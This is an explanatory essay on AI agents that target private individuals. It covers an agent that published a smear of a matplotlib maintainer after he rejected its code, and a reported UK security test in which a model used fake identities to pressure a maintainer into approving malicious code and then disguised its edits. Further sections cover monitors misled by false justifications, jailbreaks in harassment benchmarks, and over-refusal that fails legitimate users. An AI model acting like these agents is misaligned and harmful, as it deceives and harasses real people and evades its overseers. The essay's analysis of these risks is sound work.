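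Parts of the post were true. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post's complaint that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", which is roughly why he closed the request. The agent had also found that Shambaugh had contributed his own speed improvements to matplotlib, and it accused him of hypocrisy for rejecting the same kind of work from an AI. It concluded that his real motives were insecurity and a wish to protect his position. It also used what it had found about him elsewhere to argue that he was better than this.

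The contributions were real, but the agent had no evidence about Shambaugh's motives. The accusation also left out that he had set this task aside to teach somebody. His improvements and the agent's would have been comparable if faster code had been the only aim. He says the agent's posts also contained "obvious factual hallucinations", or false statements the model had made up.

Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its post without his account or the original discussion. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone, but by then people were arguing about Shambaugh's character.

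The technology site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. So within days, a search for his name could turn up false material from two unrelated AI systems.

Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' sites, and he knew from the start that the author was software, not an obsessive person who might want to hurt him. Ines would probably not know that, and she might not have time or skill to publish a rebuttal the same day.

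### The operator's account

The agent published an apology within days but left the attack online. The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. They had set it up to find and fix bugs in scientific software, using OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work for long periods through its own accounts.

The operator had told the agent to blog often about its work and to answer comments without asking first, but says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. When the agent reported the criticism, they told it only to "act more professional". They did not explain why they kept it running for six more days.

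They also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

The operator published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and push back against anyone who tried to intimidate it, but none to investigate or attack people. The one firm rule, not to be an asshole or leak anything private, was followed by "Everything else is fair game." The ban on leaks didn't protect Shambaugh, because his record of contributions was already public.

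### Did the agent act alone?

GitHub's records show the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in. Hardly anyone could have kept this up by hand, so software probably did most of the work. But the records don't include the operator's private messages, so they can't rule out a short instruction to retaliate.

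Shambaugh therefore combines several clues. The agent produced its research and two long posts faster than a person could have, in a style typical of AI. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll. The personality file also helps explain the attack, although it could be fake.

The agent wrote on GitHub that the operator's guidance had come only after the attack. In the same discussion it claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against reading much into the comment. Language models can write a plausible history of their own actions whether or not it is true.

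Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without anyone directing or approving it, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it or prompted a chatbot by hand while posing as an agent. Even if the agent acted alone, he can't tell whether the operator wrote the combative lines in its personality file or the agent added them. OpenClaw's default version of that file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator claims not to know when one of the lines, "Don't stand down", appeared.

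These odds are a subjective estimate and depend partly on the account of the agent's anonymous operator, who has reason to play down their own role. Nobody else can verify what the operator told the agent. 404 Media calls it an "alleged AI agent" and notes that a huge amount of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was human activity passed off as AI behaviour. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that attributed an estimated 54% of Moltbook's activity to humans.

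Some of Shambaugh's readers were sceptical too. One thought the attack differed too much in tone from the rest of the agent's blog, and suspected that the operator had taken the rejection personally and been role-playing through the agent. Another objected to Shambaugh's remark that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece when used through their own websites. This reader argued that nobody would ask for a hit piece in those words, and that an operator would instead request an emotional response to discrimination. If that is right, a model having written the post is little evidence of whether someone asked for it.

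Shambaugh thinks that whether an operator ordered the attack matters less than people assume, because harassment that is easy to order and harassment that nobody ordered are both alarming. But it matters a good deal for prevention, because an operator who directs an attack has to give an instruction, which a model can refuse.

### Fake accounts in a UK security test

In a second case, the instructions are less in doubt because the testers had full records of what they had told the model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave seven models a security challenge in which they had to find protected data on a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In ten of the 122 runs described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live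 internet, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the unauthorised Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then submitted malicious code to an open-source GitHub project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. One of its accounts posed as an independent reviewer. When an outsider warned publicly that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and kept trying.

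The code was never approved, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. AISI had not told it to avoid deception either, because it did not think models with safety training needed that instruction. Errors in some versions of the task made it look impossible without breaking the rules, but in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still broke the rules. Willison considers the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters. Those conditions explain how Mythos 5 could reach the maintainer, but not why it used deception.

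### Telling the model that the target was real

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident.

A long task can produce more text than a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that wrongly suggested it was in a simulation. They added up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the responses of websites and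 people.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs when the summary contained all 16 details. The team also stopped at the same point and asked the model about the situation. Once the summary contained about four of the details, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. So it could reach the right conclusion when asked, but didn't act on it during the task.

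When the team also added a section prohibiting attacks, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. A direct ban was far more effective than facts about the person, but anyone setting up an agent would have to foresee what to ban.

Other models also attacked after saying that an attack would cause harm, though less consistently than Mythos 5. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between words and actions in just three models, all versions of Claude. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replay.

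The models often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 argued, for example, that a real developer would rarely advertise the use of AI coding tools and that an invitation to contribute looked like bait, though both are common on real developers' pages. All the clearly invalid reasons that the team found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, though they lacked the training data to check.

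The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
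| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than it looks, because the model might attack where the obstacles are smaller. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

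The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped. AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

### When a person stands in the way

The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The agents' tasks, fixing bugs and finding data on a simulated network, were legitimate, but each agent eventually needed a volunteer's approval. Each volunteer's name and work were public, and the agent could contact the volunteer or write about them.

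MJ Rathbun used this information to try to shame Shambaugh with his own record, while Mythos 5 used it to try to trick a maintainer into trusting its code. MJ Rathbun's post addressed Shambaugh as a real person throughout, so mistaking the situation for a simulation can't explain the post.

Open-source maintainers are particularly exposed because they have to consider requests from strangers and usually explain their decisions in public. A forum moderator who deletes an agent's posts or a council officer who turns down its application could be in a similar position. Ines has no such power over anyone's project, so an agent campaigning against the housing scheme would have less reason to single her out, unless her comment began to change people's minds.

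These cases don't show how often agents target people unasked. In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, investigators found no unauthorised action of this kind, and AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour is under other conditions. MJ Rathbun kept submitting code to other projects without attacking anyone else.

### Why refusing harmful requests is not enough

The man with the grudge can disguise his purpose, but his request still identifies a target, so a model can refuse it. MJ Rathbun's operator says the agent's instructions were to fix bugs and blog about the work. AISI's instructions didn't mention the maintainer either. In both cases, the model would have been wrong to refuse the original task, because nobody was in danger yet. It needed to stop later, when its own next step was to deceive or attack someone.

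The replay suggests that models may be worse at this than at judging a question they are asked directly. If a developer asks a model whether it would smear a stranger, a reassuring answer may reveal little about what the model will do twenty hours into a job. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only security challenges, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to smears.

Filters designed for other dangers may not help much. AISI had switched off filters that detect cyberattacks, and these might well have stopped Mythos 5. But they probably would not have blocked MJ Rathbun's post, because it was ordinary angry writing.

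An agent's software can instead require approval before certain actions. One of Shambaugh's readers described a system in which an agent can draft a post but a human has to release it. That system would have held MJ Rathbun's attack until a human approved it. But approval works only if the operator reads the draft, and this operator had told the agent not to ask. An anonymous operator also has little to lose by approving everything, whoever is legally liable for the agent's acts.

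A second system could also monitor the agent while it works, as AISI now plans to do in its tests. But Mythos 5's reasoning shows how an agent's explanations could mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the model's conduct because the model's false justifications made its actions look legitimate. Monitors may be safer if they give less weight to an agent's explanations and more to its actions, such as looking up a reviewer's history just after a rejection.

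Such a check would have to come early. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to be more professional only after the post about Shambaugh was public.

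## Refusal rules for private individuals and public figures

MJ Rathbun's operator said that nobody had told the agent to attack Shambaugh. That would not excuse the operator of a Claude agent today, because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes users responsible for whatever their agents do through browsers and other tools. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) concludes that operators can't excuse themselves by saying the agent acted on its own.

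A usage policy covers what customers may not do with a model, not what the model will refuse. Anthropic notes that triggering an automatic block doesn't by itself mean a user has broken a rule. OpenAI has a usage policy too, and it also publishes the Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave.

### What OpenAI tells its models

In the October version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. The models could say more about public figures, within limits. For example, a model could give out a mayor's office phone number but not the mayor's personal one.

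Under this rule, whether a model refuses depends mainly on the type of information and partly on the person's status. Information isn't free to use just because it is public, so a model should withhold the mayor's personal number even if an old campaign leaflet that lists it is still online. The model also doesn't have to guess why the user wants the information.

OpenAI separates hard rules from defaults, which users can change. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to "roast" them. The model should generally agree, because the rule against abuse is only a default. That user is the target of the insults, whereas the man with the grudge asks for an insulting message to Ines. OpenAI is stricter about privacy. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists instructions for violating personal privacy, along with instructions for building a bomb,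 as things a model should never provide.

The Spec also covers harm that can occur without a malicious user, such as when a model shares inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify. OpenAI classes this as an error in carrying out a task. A model would make such an error if a curious neighbour asked about Ines and it told them, falsely, that she leaves her son alone at night.

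Ines has to rely on the privacy rule for protection, because a note on her profile asking AI models to leave her alone wouldn't opt her out of searches. OpenAI tells its models to ignore instructions they find on web pages unless someone with authority has told them otherwise, because an attacker could plant commands there.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users under 18. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version organised around five values, including harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. The privacy rule has therefore probably survived in substance, although its wording may have changed.

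Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The older example of the mayor has the same weakness. Few people would argue for giving out a mayor's personal number, but it is less clear what a model should say about someone who left the council ten years ago.

### What Anthropic forbids its users to do

Anthropic's main rule on this subject depends on the user's purpose. Users may not identify or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity, or compile dossiers on them, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". The rule is the same whether the target is a public figure, such as a mayor, or a private individual, such as a pharmacy worker.

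Anthropic added this wording after June 2024. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) banned harassment and banned tracking people's location or communications without their consent, but it didn't mention unmasking people or compiling dossiers. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that later versions took effect on 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026. The wording may be newer than the practice, since Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications of existing rules.

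A separate rule prohibits users from tracking a person without consent, even if they have no harmful purpose. This covers monitoring the person's movements, online activities or associations, including by analysing data that somebody has already collected. Read literally, it could cover the curious parent who asks a model to go through a neighbour's old posts. Anthropic exempts several activities, including journalism, content moderation and authorised security research, as long as nobody uses them for a prohibited purpose.

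Anthropic bans combining personal data from several sources into profiles for sale or disclosure without the subjects' awareness and agreement, but only when the profile furthers another use its policy prohibits. A company that compiles profiles for ordinary marketing might not break this particular rule.

For agents, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* is stricter than the main policy about combining facts. It bans profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances, for any purpose. It also explicitly bans impersonating either private or public individuals without their consent. But it is looser about monitoring. It bans monitoring people's online activities "without notification or consent", which suggests that notifying them would be enough, while the main policy requires consent.

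In November 2026, Anthropic dropped its ban on personalized political targeting based on individual data. Its *Usage Policy update* had listed such targeting among the activities it wanted to prohibit as misleading or invasive. The new policy focuses on attempts to deceive or intimidate voters. Unless another rule prevents it, a campaign could now use Ines's comment about housing to write her an honest message about housing policy.

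Another change could make smears easier to publish. Rijo reports that the previous policy treated automatically generated content for external publication as a high-risk use, so a human had to review it. The new list of high-risk uses omits such content. The old requirement might have covered a blog like MJ Rathbun's, depending on whether a blog written by a coding agent counts as media.

### What the rules depend on

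The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, with possible exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. Meta's 2025 policy for its Llama 4 models bans collecting or inferring private or sensitive information about individuals unless the user has a legal right to do so. Because it mentions inferring, it is one of the few rules that clearly cover attribute inference. xAI's January 2025 policy prohibits violating a person's privacy but gives little guidance on what that means.

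Each basis for a rule works well for some requests and badly for others.

| What the rule depends on | Example | A case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| The person's status | OpenAI lets a model say more about public figures | Someone who was famous for a week |
| The type of information | OpenAI withholds private details even if they are online | A victim who needs to know whether an abuser has moved nearby |
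| The user's purpose | Anthropic bans unmasking people in order to harm them | A stalker who gives no reason |
| Combining facts | Anthropic bans agents from building profiles on personal circumstances | A biographer |
| Consent | Google and Anthropic ban tracking people without it | Someone following the accounts of a swindler who robbed them |

A company can use several of these rules at once, but then it has to decide which one prevails when they conflict. OpenAI's general answer for its most important rules is that the model should do nothing if two of them conflict.

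### Five requests

If a resident wants to complain about a bus stop and asks for a councillor's phone number, Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules both allow a model to give the office number. Suppose instead that a reporter asks where the councillor lives, because the council is about to vote on a housing scheme and the councillor may own a house beside it. Anthropic's exemption for journalism would help the reporter. OpenAI's rule would probably still protect the address, but a model could look for the councillor's published declaration of interests, which might show whether the councillor has a stake in the vote without revealing where they live.

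People who become famous by accident are a harder case. For example, a passenger films a woman losing her temper with a bus driver, two million people watch the video, and a viewer asks a model who she is and where she works. Her part in a public controversy may justify discussing what she did, but she holds no office and did not choose the attention. Her workplace is less obviously private than her home address, but publishing it could bring her employer hundreds of angry calls. OpenAI's rule leaves the model to judge all this from context. Under Anthropic's rules, the answer depends on the viewer's purpose, which the viewer hasn't stated, rather than on her fame. Courts have tests for who counts as a public figure, but they designed them for lawsuits.

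The rules may fail someone who is trying to protect herself. For example, a woman who left a violent partner hears that he may have moved to her town, and asks a model to check whether he has. She doesn't want to harm him, so Anthropic's ban on hostile dossiers doesn't apply. Its ban on tracking people without consent might apply, because self-protection isn't among the listed exemptions. OpenAI also tells its models to withhold details such as addresses.

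A model should be cautious here because a violent man looking for a partner who has fled could tell the same story with the roles reversed, and a model that believed him could put her life in danger. A model can still help the woman without locating anyone. It can explain how protection orders work and help her contact a domestic violence service, where trained staff can assess the risk.

A model has little reason to refuse a tenant who asks whether a landlord has a record of wrongly keeping deposits, because the question concerns how the landlord does business. Anthropic's rules are more demanding when a landlord asks about a tenant, who could lose a home. Anyone who uses Claude to rank or reject rental applications must have a qualified person review the recommendation and tell the applicant that AI played a part. Anthropic also bans rating people's trustworthiness without notice or consent.

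In the last request, someone asks for the real name behind the account that defended the housing scheme. The man with the grudge might ask this, but so might a reporter who suspects that the developer is posing as a local resident. A model following OpenAI's rule could reasonably refuse both, because a name that someone has deliberately withheld is probably private. Anthropic's rules would allow the reporter's request and forbid the man's, even though the two could be worded identically.

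### Grok's answers about 33 private people

Home addresses should be the easiest case for a refusal rule, because a model can recognise an address without knowing anything about the user. In December 2025 the news site Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 private people, and Grok immediately returned current home addresses for ten of them. In a follow-up, Futurism asked for advice on stalking, and Grok gave it. xAI's policy already forbade users from violating people's privacy, but Grok still helped them do it.

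The ten addresses cover about 30% of the names, but this figure doesn't measure how often Grok refused. Grok may have tried to find some of the other addresses and failed, in which case poor search results would have protected those people. The names also weren't a random sample, so the share could be quite different for another group.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, asked four other chatbots for an address, and all four refused, at least at first. Commercial chatbots can therefore refuse such requests. But the comparison is too small to rank the companies, and a first refusal doesn't show whether a chatbot would still refuse if the user rephrased the question or offered a sympathetic reason.

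People-search sites already sell many home addresses in the United States, so Grok may have revealed little that a determined stalker couldn't have bought. But a chatbot removes a few steps that might give an impulsive person time to reconsider. Unlike those sites, it can also discuss what to do with the address in the same conversation.

Even a company with a clear rule can't be sure its model will follow it. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Model Spec. Training may not have caught up with a recent change to the Spec, or may accidentally have taught the wrong behaviour. No training can cover every situation that users create, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones in other situations. The Spec also includes behaviour that OpenAI plans for its models up to about three months ahead.

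A single model can also be inconsistent. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to build profiles, it refused only some of the time, so a user who is refused may only have to try again.

### When refusing does harm

A model that refuses too much also fails people with legitimate requests. In Kim and colleagues' study of cyberattacks, Gemini refused to collect professors' contact details. That looks prudent in that context, but the same refusal would not help a student trying to find a supervisor.

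Reporters routinely do things that resemble stalking. To investigate a corrupt official, a reporter may need to connect a company's address with a relative's name and a pseudonymous account, without the official's consent. If models refuse every request that involves a named person and several sources, they will refuse to help with some of the most valuable reporting. They will also turn away people who want to check whether an investment adviser has a licence, or whether someone from a dating app is who they claim to be.

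Refusals burden some people more than others. A newspaper has researchers and database subscriptions, so a refused reporter loses only an afternoon. A tenant or a victim of abuse may have only the chatbot. The man with the grudge has just five posts to read and can read them without a chatbot.

Still, how the two errors compare depends on the type of information. A user who is refused an answer can often look elsewhere, but an address can't be taken back once a stalker has it. This is a strong reason to withhold home addresses, daily routines and the location of someone's children, even from users who probably mean well. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a landlord's court record or a councillor's votes, which don't help anyone find the person at home. Refusing to discuss those mainly helps people who have behaved badly.

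A model can also answer part of a question. It could tell the viewer of the bus video what happened and how the bus company responded, without naming the woman. It could confirm to a dating app user that a photograph shows a well-known actor, which exposes the fraud without identifying the fraudster. Partial answers are less useful when the user needs to know who someone is, as the reporter who suspects the developer does.

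### Why intent is hard to read

OpenAI acknowledges that a model can rely only on the current interaction, which rarely shows the user's full situation, their intent or what they will do with the answer. It gives this as one reason for writing specific rules, which also make a model's behaviour more predictable.

Asking the user for a reason has limited value. Dishonest users can invent one, and someone with an abusive partner may not want to tell a chatbot about it. The question would still stop some people who had not thought about what they were doing, such as a parent who only wanted to win an argument in a group chat.

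Even a fairly accurate filter would mostly block harmless requests. Suppose that one in every 1,000 requests to find somebody comes from a user who means harm, and that a filter blocks 90% of these requests and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the blocked requests would be malicious. These numbers are invented, but the problem remains whenever abuse is rare and harmless requests look similar to malicious ones.

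Companies can act against users as well as refuse requests. Rijo notes that Anthropic's old policy allowed it to restrict a customer's access if it learned of a violation, while the new one requires only a suspicion. The new policy also adds warnings and limits to suspension and termination as possible responses. Acting on suspicion makes sense if proof usually arrives after the victim has received the message, and a warning does less damage than a ban if the suspicion is wrong. But a reporter investigating a pseudonymous account could easily look suspicious.

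Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. This figure covers every kind of violation, so it can't show how many users were trying to find or frighten someone, or how many bans were mistakes.

### Harmless questions that add up

The man with the grudge can build a dossier himself from the answers to separate questions. He could ask a model to summarise a local discussion about housing, then ask when hospital pharmacies change shifts, and later ask who appears in a photograph on a hospital's public page. Each question has an innocent use, and none of the answers needs to contain a private fact.

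A rule about types of information works poorly against someone who compiles a dossier through separate questions, because the model applies the rule to one answer at a time. Anthropic's ban on compiling dossiers fits this problem better, but the company can enforce it only if it notices that the questions belong together. That is feasible within one conversation, but harder if the person spreads the questions over several weeks. It is even harder if they use several accounts, which Anthropic forbids when the aim is to avoid detection. If they divide the questions among several companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator divided the agent's work, no company sees enough to recognise the pattern.

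Closer monitoring would reduce everyone else's privacy. To connect a question about shifts with one about a photograph from last month, a company would have to examine its customers' past conversations and infer what they were planning. It would therefore have to build profiles of its customers to protect Ines from being profiled. Most of those customers are harmless, and some are asking about their own illnesses, debts or marriages.

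One compromise is to check the model's own work for signs that an answer narrows a description down to one person, or that an agent has gone from researching a topic to researching an individual. This would identify the moments when the user's motive matters most, though it wouldn't reveal the motive. It could have flagged when MJ Rathbun turned from matplotlib's code to Shambaugh's past. It would also flag many ordinary searches for a plumber or an old friend, so a flag would be a better reason to take more care than to refuse.

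### Models that companies don't control

All these rules depend on a company running the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own hardware. A model refuses mainly because its developer trained it to, and a person who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. The developer can't see what that person asks, filter the altered copy's answers, or cut off their access.

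Meta's ban on inferring private information still applies to people who download Llama, since they accept it along with the licence. But Meta can't enforce the licence unless it learns that someone has broken it, so a person who sends anonymous threats from a home computer has little reason to fear enforcement.

Commercial models may be more capable, but targeting one person doesn't always require the best model. Small models wrote Czybik and colleagues' phishing emails and produced the best imitations of friends in the study by Shi and colleagues.

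Refusals by commercial models therefore help most against people who act on impulse with whatever chatbot they already use. The anonymous user who reportedly got a plan from Grok for attacking a lawyer in Minneapolis may have been one of them. Someone willing to download and alter a model has prepared for longer and may be more dangerous as a result.

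## Testing models without harming real people

A developer could test whether its commercial model would help the man with the grudge by asking it to identify a real person like Ines and write something to frighten her. Nobody would be hurt if the model refused, but if it complied, the developer would hold a profile of a stranger who had never agreed to take part. The search company that handled the model's queries might keep them, and the profile might name the wrong person.

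A realistic test needs the traces a real person leaves online, and the better the model does, the more the test exposes that person. Testers avoid this harm by choosing their subjects carefully or stopping before the last step, but either choice limits what they can conclude from the results.

### Whose posts to use

| Subject | What a test measures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Invented person | Every step, including threats and smears | The disorder of a real person's history online |
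| Consenting volunteer | Whether inferences are right, including those that no public page confirms | People who would never volunteer |
| Public figure | How a model sorts through plentiful material | Obscure people, about whom a model has to search and guess |
| Real account with a known owner | Precision and recall when linking accounts to names | People who work hard to stay hidden |

A test that ends in a threat is safe only if its subject is an invented person. An invented person has no online history, so a live search will find either nothing or a real person with the same name. Testers therefore have to write the posts and web pages themselves and keep the model off the real internet.

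Volunteers can check whether a profile of them is accurate, as they did for Chen and colleagues' agent, but they can consent only for themselves. Ines could agree to a test of her posts, but not for the colleagues in the pharmacy photograph or a stranger whom the model mistakes for her.

Testing a model on public figures puts fewer private facts at risk. But its training data may include information about a mayor, and company rules let it say more about a mayor than about Ines, so its answers about a mayor don't reliably predict its answers about Ines. With real accounts whose owners are known, such as those of the Hacker News users in Lermen and colleagues' study, testers can count how many names a model gets right and wrong. But the owners didn't agree to let a model search for them just by publishing their names.

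Different steps in targeting someone, from finding them to frightening them, need different test subjects. A developer could use volunteers or accounts whose owners are already known to measure how well a model identifies people, then use invented people to test whether it will write a frightening message.

### Real people, invented interviews

AgentDoxx is a compromise that combines real people's identities with invented interviews. Wen and Li started with a Reddit forum where people say who they are and take questions from strangers. They kept 822 people whose posts linked to at least one working page with usable information. A language model listed facts from those pages, and GPT-5.4-mini turned each list into an interview about using AI at work, modelled on the interviews Anthropic had published.

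Two other models checked the interviews for explicit identifiers, contradictions with the source facts, and topics that didn't suit the speaker's job. People reviewed every interview that either model flagged. For example, they removed a company's name if the speaker had founded the company, but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there.

To see whether the interviews were realistic, Wen and Li showed 30 people 50 invented and 50 real ones. The readers identified which was which 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. They judged about 70% of each kind to be real.

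This shows that the interviews sound natural, but they may contain more clues about the person than real ones would. GPT-5.4-mini was told to include as many of the listed facts about the person as it could without spoiling the conversation, and about half of them appeared, either directly or by implication.

The test covered 15 set-ups of various models, with an open instruction to identify the interviewee. Those with web access could make up to ten searches per interview. Wen and Li blocked results from the Reddit forum, which would have revealed the answers. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews, and two of the five used open-weight models. When the person's name appeared in the search results, models gave the right answer 91% of the time, but even the most successful set-up retrieved the name in only 53% of interviews.

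With web search turned off, three open-weight models still identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees. With search on, one of them, Kimi K3, often guessed a name first and then used the web to confirm it. When Wen and Li reran those cases without search, it was still right in 81% of them.

A model is unlikely to know Ines in this way. In AgentDoxx, 57% of the people are journalists, filmmakers, company founders and chief executives, professors or actors. Even among these, the models found an average of 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors when only confident guesses were counted, probably because many actors share each film credit while a professor's publications point to one person. The choice of subjects therefore affected the results far more than the choice among the five best set-ups, which were within 1.3 percentage points of one another.

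The 822 people had answered questions on Reddit, but they hadn't volunteered for this research. If one of the interviews leaked, it could attribute opinions about AI to a named journalist who had never expressed them. Wen and Li have withheld the interviews and the names, and plan to let other researchers run tests through a controlled service.

### Forty-three matches and no answer key

Wen and Li used invented interviews because they couldn't properly score their results on real ones. They had run an agent on all 1,250 of Anthropic's redacted interviews and got a confident result for 124. Sixty of those pointed to Anthropic's dataset itself and three to a business, which left 61 named people.

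They then repeated the search up to four times for each interview. They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of the four runs, with high confidence in at least two. They also rechecked the 60 dataset results and added one match from a second method. This left 43 interviews with an accepted match, or 3.4% of the total. Other researchers had earlier counted 53, including matches to small groups.

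"Verified" here means that repeated runs agreed. That removes lucky guesses, but a model that misreads a clue the same way each time would also pass. Without the interviewees' names, nobody can say how many of the 43 matches are right or how many identifiable people the agent missed. Publishing the matches would settle some cases, but it would expose participants or implicate people who were never interviewed.

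The 3.4% and 48% figures from AgentDoxx measure different things. The invented interviews describe people with a public presence and may contain more clues than usual, while the real ones had to pass a strict check. The true risk for an ordinary interviewee could easily fall outside the range between the two figures.

The second method hid the purpose of the search by asking a model to carry out a series of harmless-looking steps that ended in a search for public works matching the interview. It never asked the model to identify anyone. This method found 27 of the 43 people, compared with 42 for the open request. A model that refused only open requests to unmask someone would therefore have protected few of those 27.

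### Openly malicious requests

Most tests of harassment avoid real people. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) has ten basic tasks for each of 11 kinds of harm, including harassment, and four versions of each task. The agent uses simulated tools, so its searches return prepared results and its emails are never sent. The tasks contain no real names or addresses. Each task also has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which helps to distinguish a model that refuses a task from one that can't do it.

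The harm score measures how much of each task the agent completes. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the tasks and scored 13.5%, while Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% and scored 82.2%. A jailbreak, wording designed to get past a model's safety training, raised Claude's score to 68.7%. These models are long out of date, and the scores combine harassment with fraud, terrorism and other categories. Refusal rates differed between categories, so a model with a good average could still do poorly on harassment.

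A later test, the Online Harassment Agentic Benchmark, covers only harassment and lets it develop over a conversation. In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated conversations from real abusive posts on Instagram and Twitter, then had one AI agent harass another for up to ten turns. They compared agents that knew only their role and goal with agents that also had abusive conversations in memory, instructions to plan, or further training on abuse. A judge model put each message into one or more of eight categories of abuse, or marked it as a refusal.

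Given only a role and a goal, Llama 3.1 produced harassment in 64% of conversations and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 39%. After training on abuse, the rates rose to 97% and 99%. The abstract makes this training seem to have hardly affected Gemini, because its 98.46% figure for the untrained model comes from a version that already had planning instructions. The abstract also reports refusal rates of 1–2% for both trained models, but the detailed results show about 5% for Gemini.

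The models also changed differently as conversations went on, which a one-message test would have missed. When Padhi and colleagues gave the ordinary models abusive conversations as memory, Llama's rate of insults fell from 41% in the first turn to 13% in the fifth, while Gemini's rose from 48% to 73%.

Insults and flaming (heated, offensive or vulgar arguing) were the most common abuse from the trained Llama, appearing in about 87% and 81% of conversations, compared with 12% for threats, blackmail or intimidation. But the victim in these conversations is software with no posts to search, so the benchmark measures how readily a model abuses someone and hardly tests how it would use what it knows about them. A polite note to Ines that mentions her greyhound and her night shifts might not fit any of the eight categories.

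### Asking in several steps

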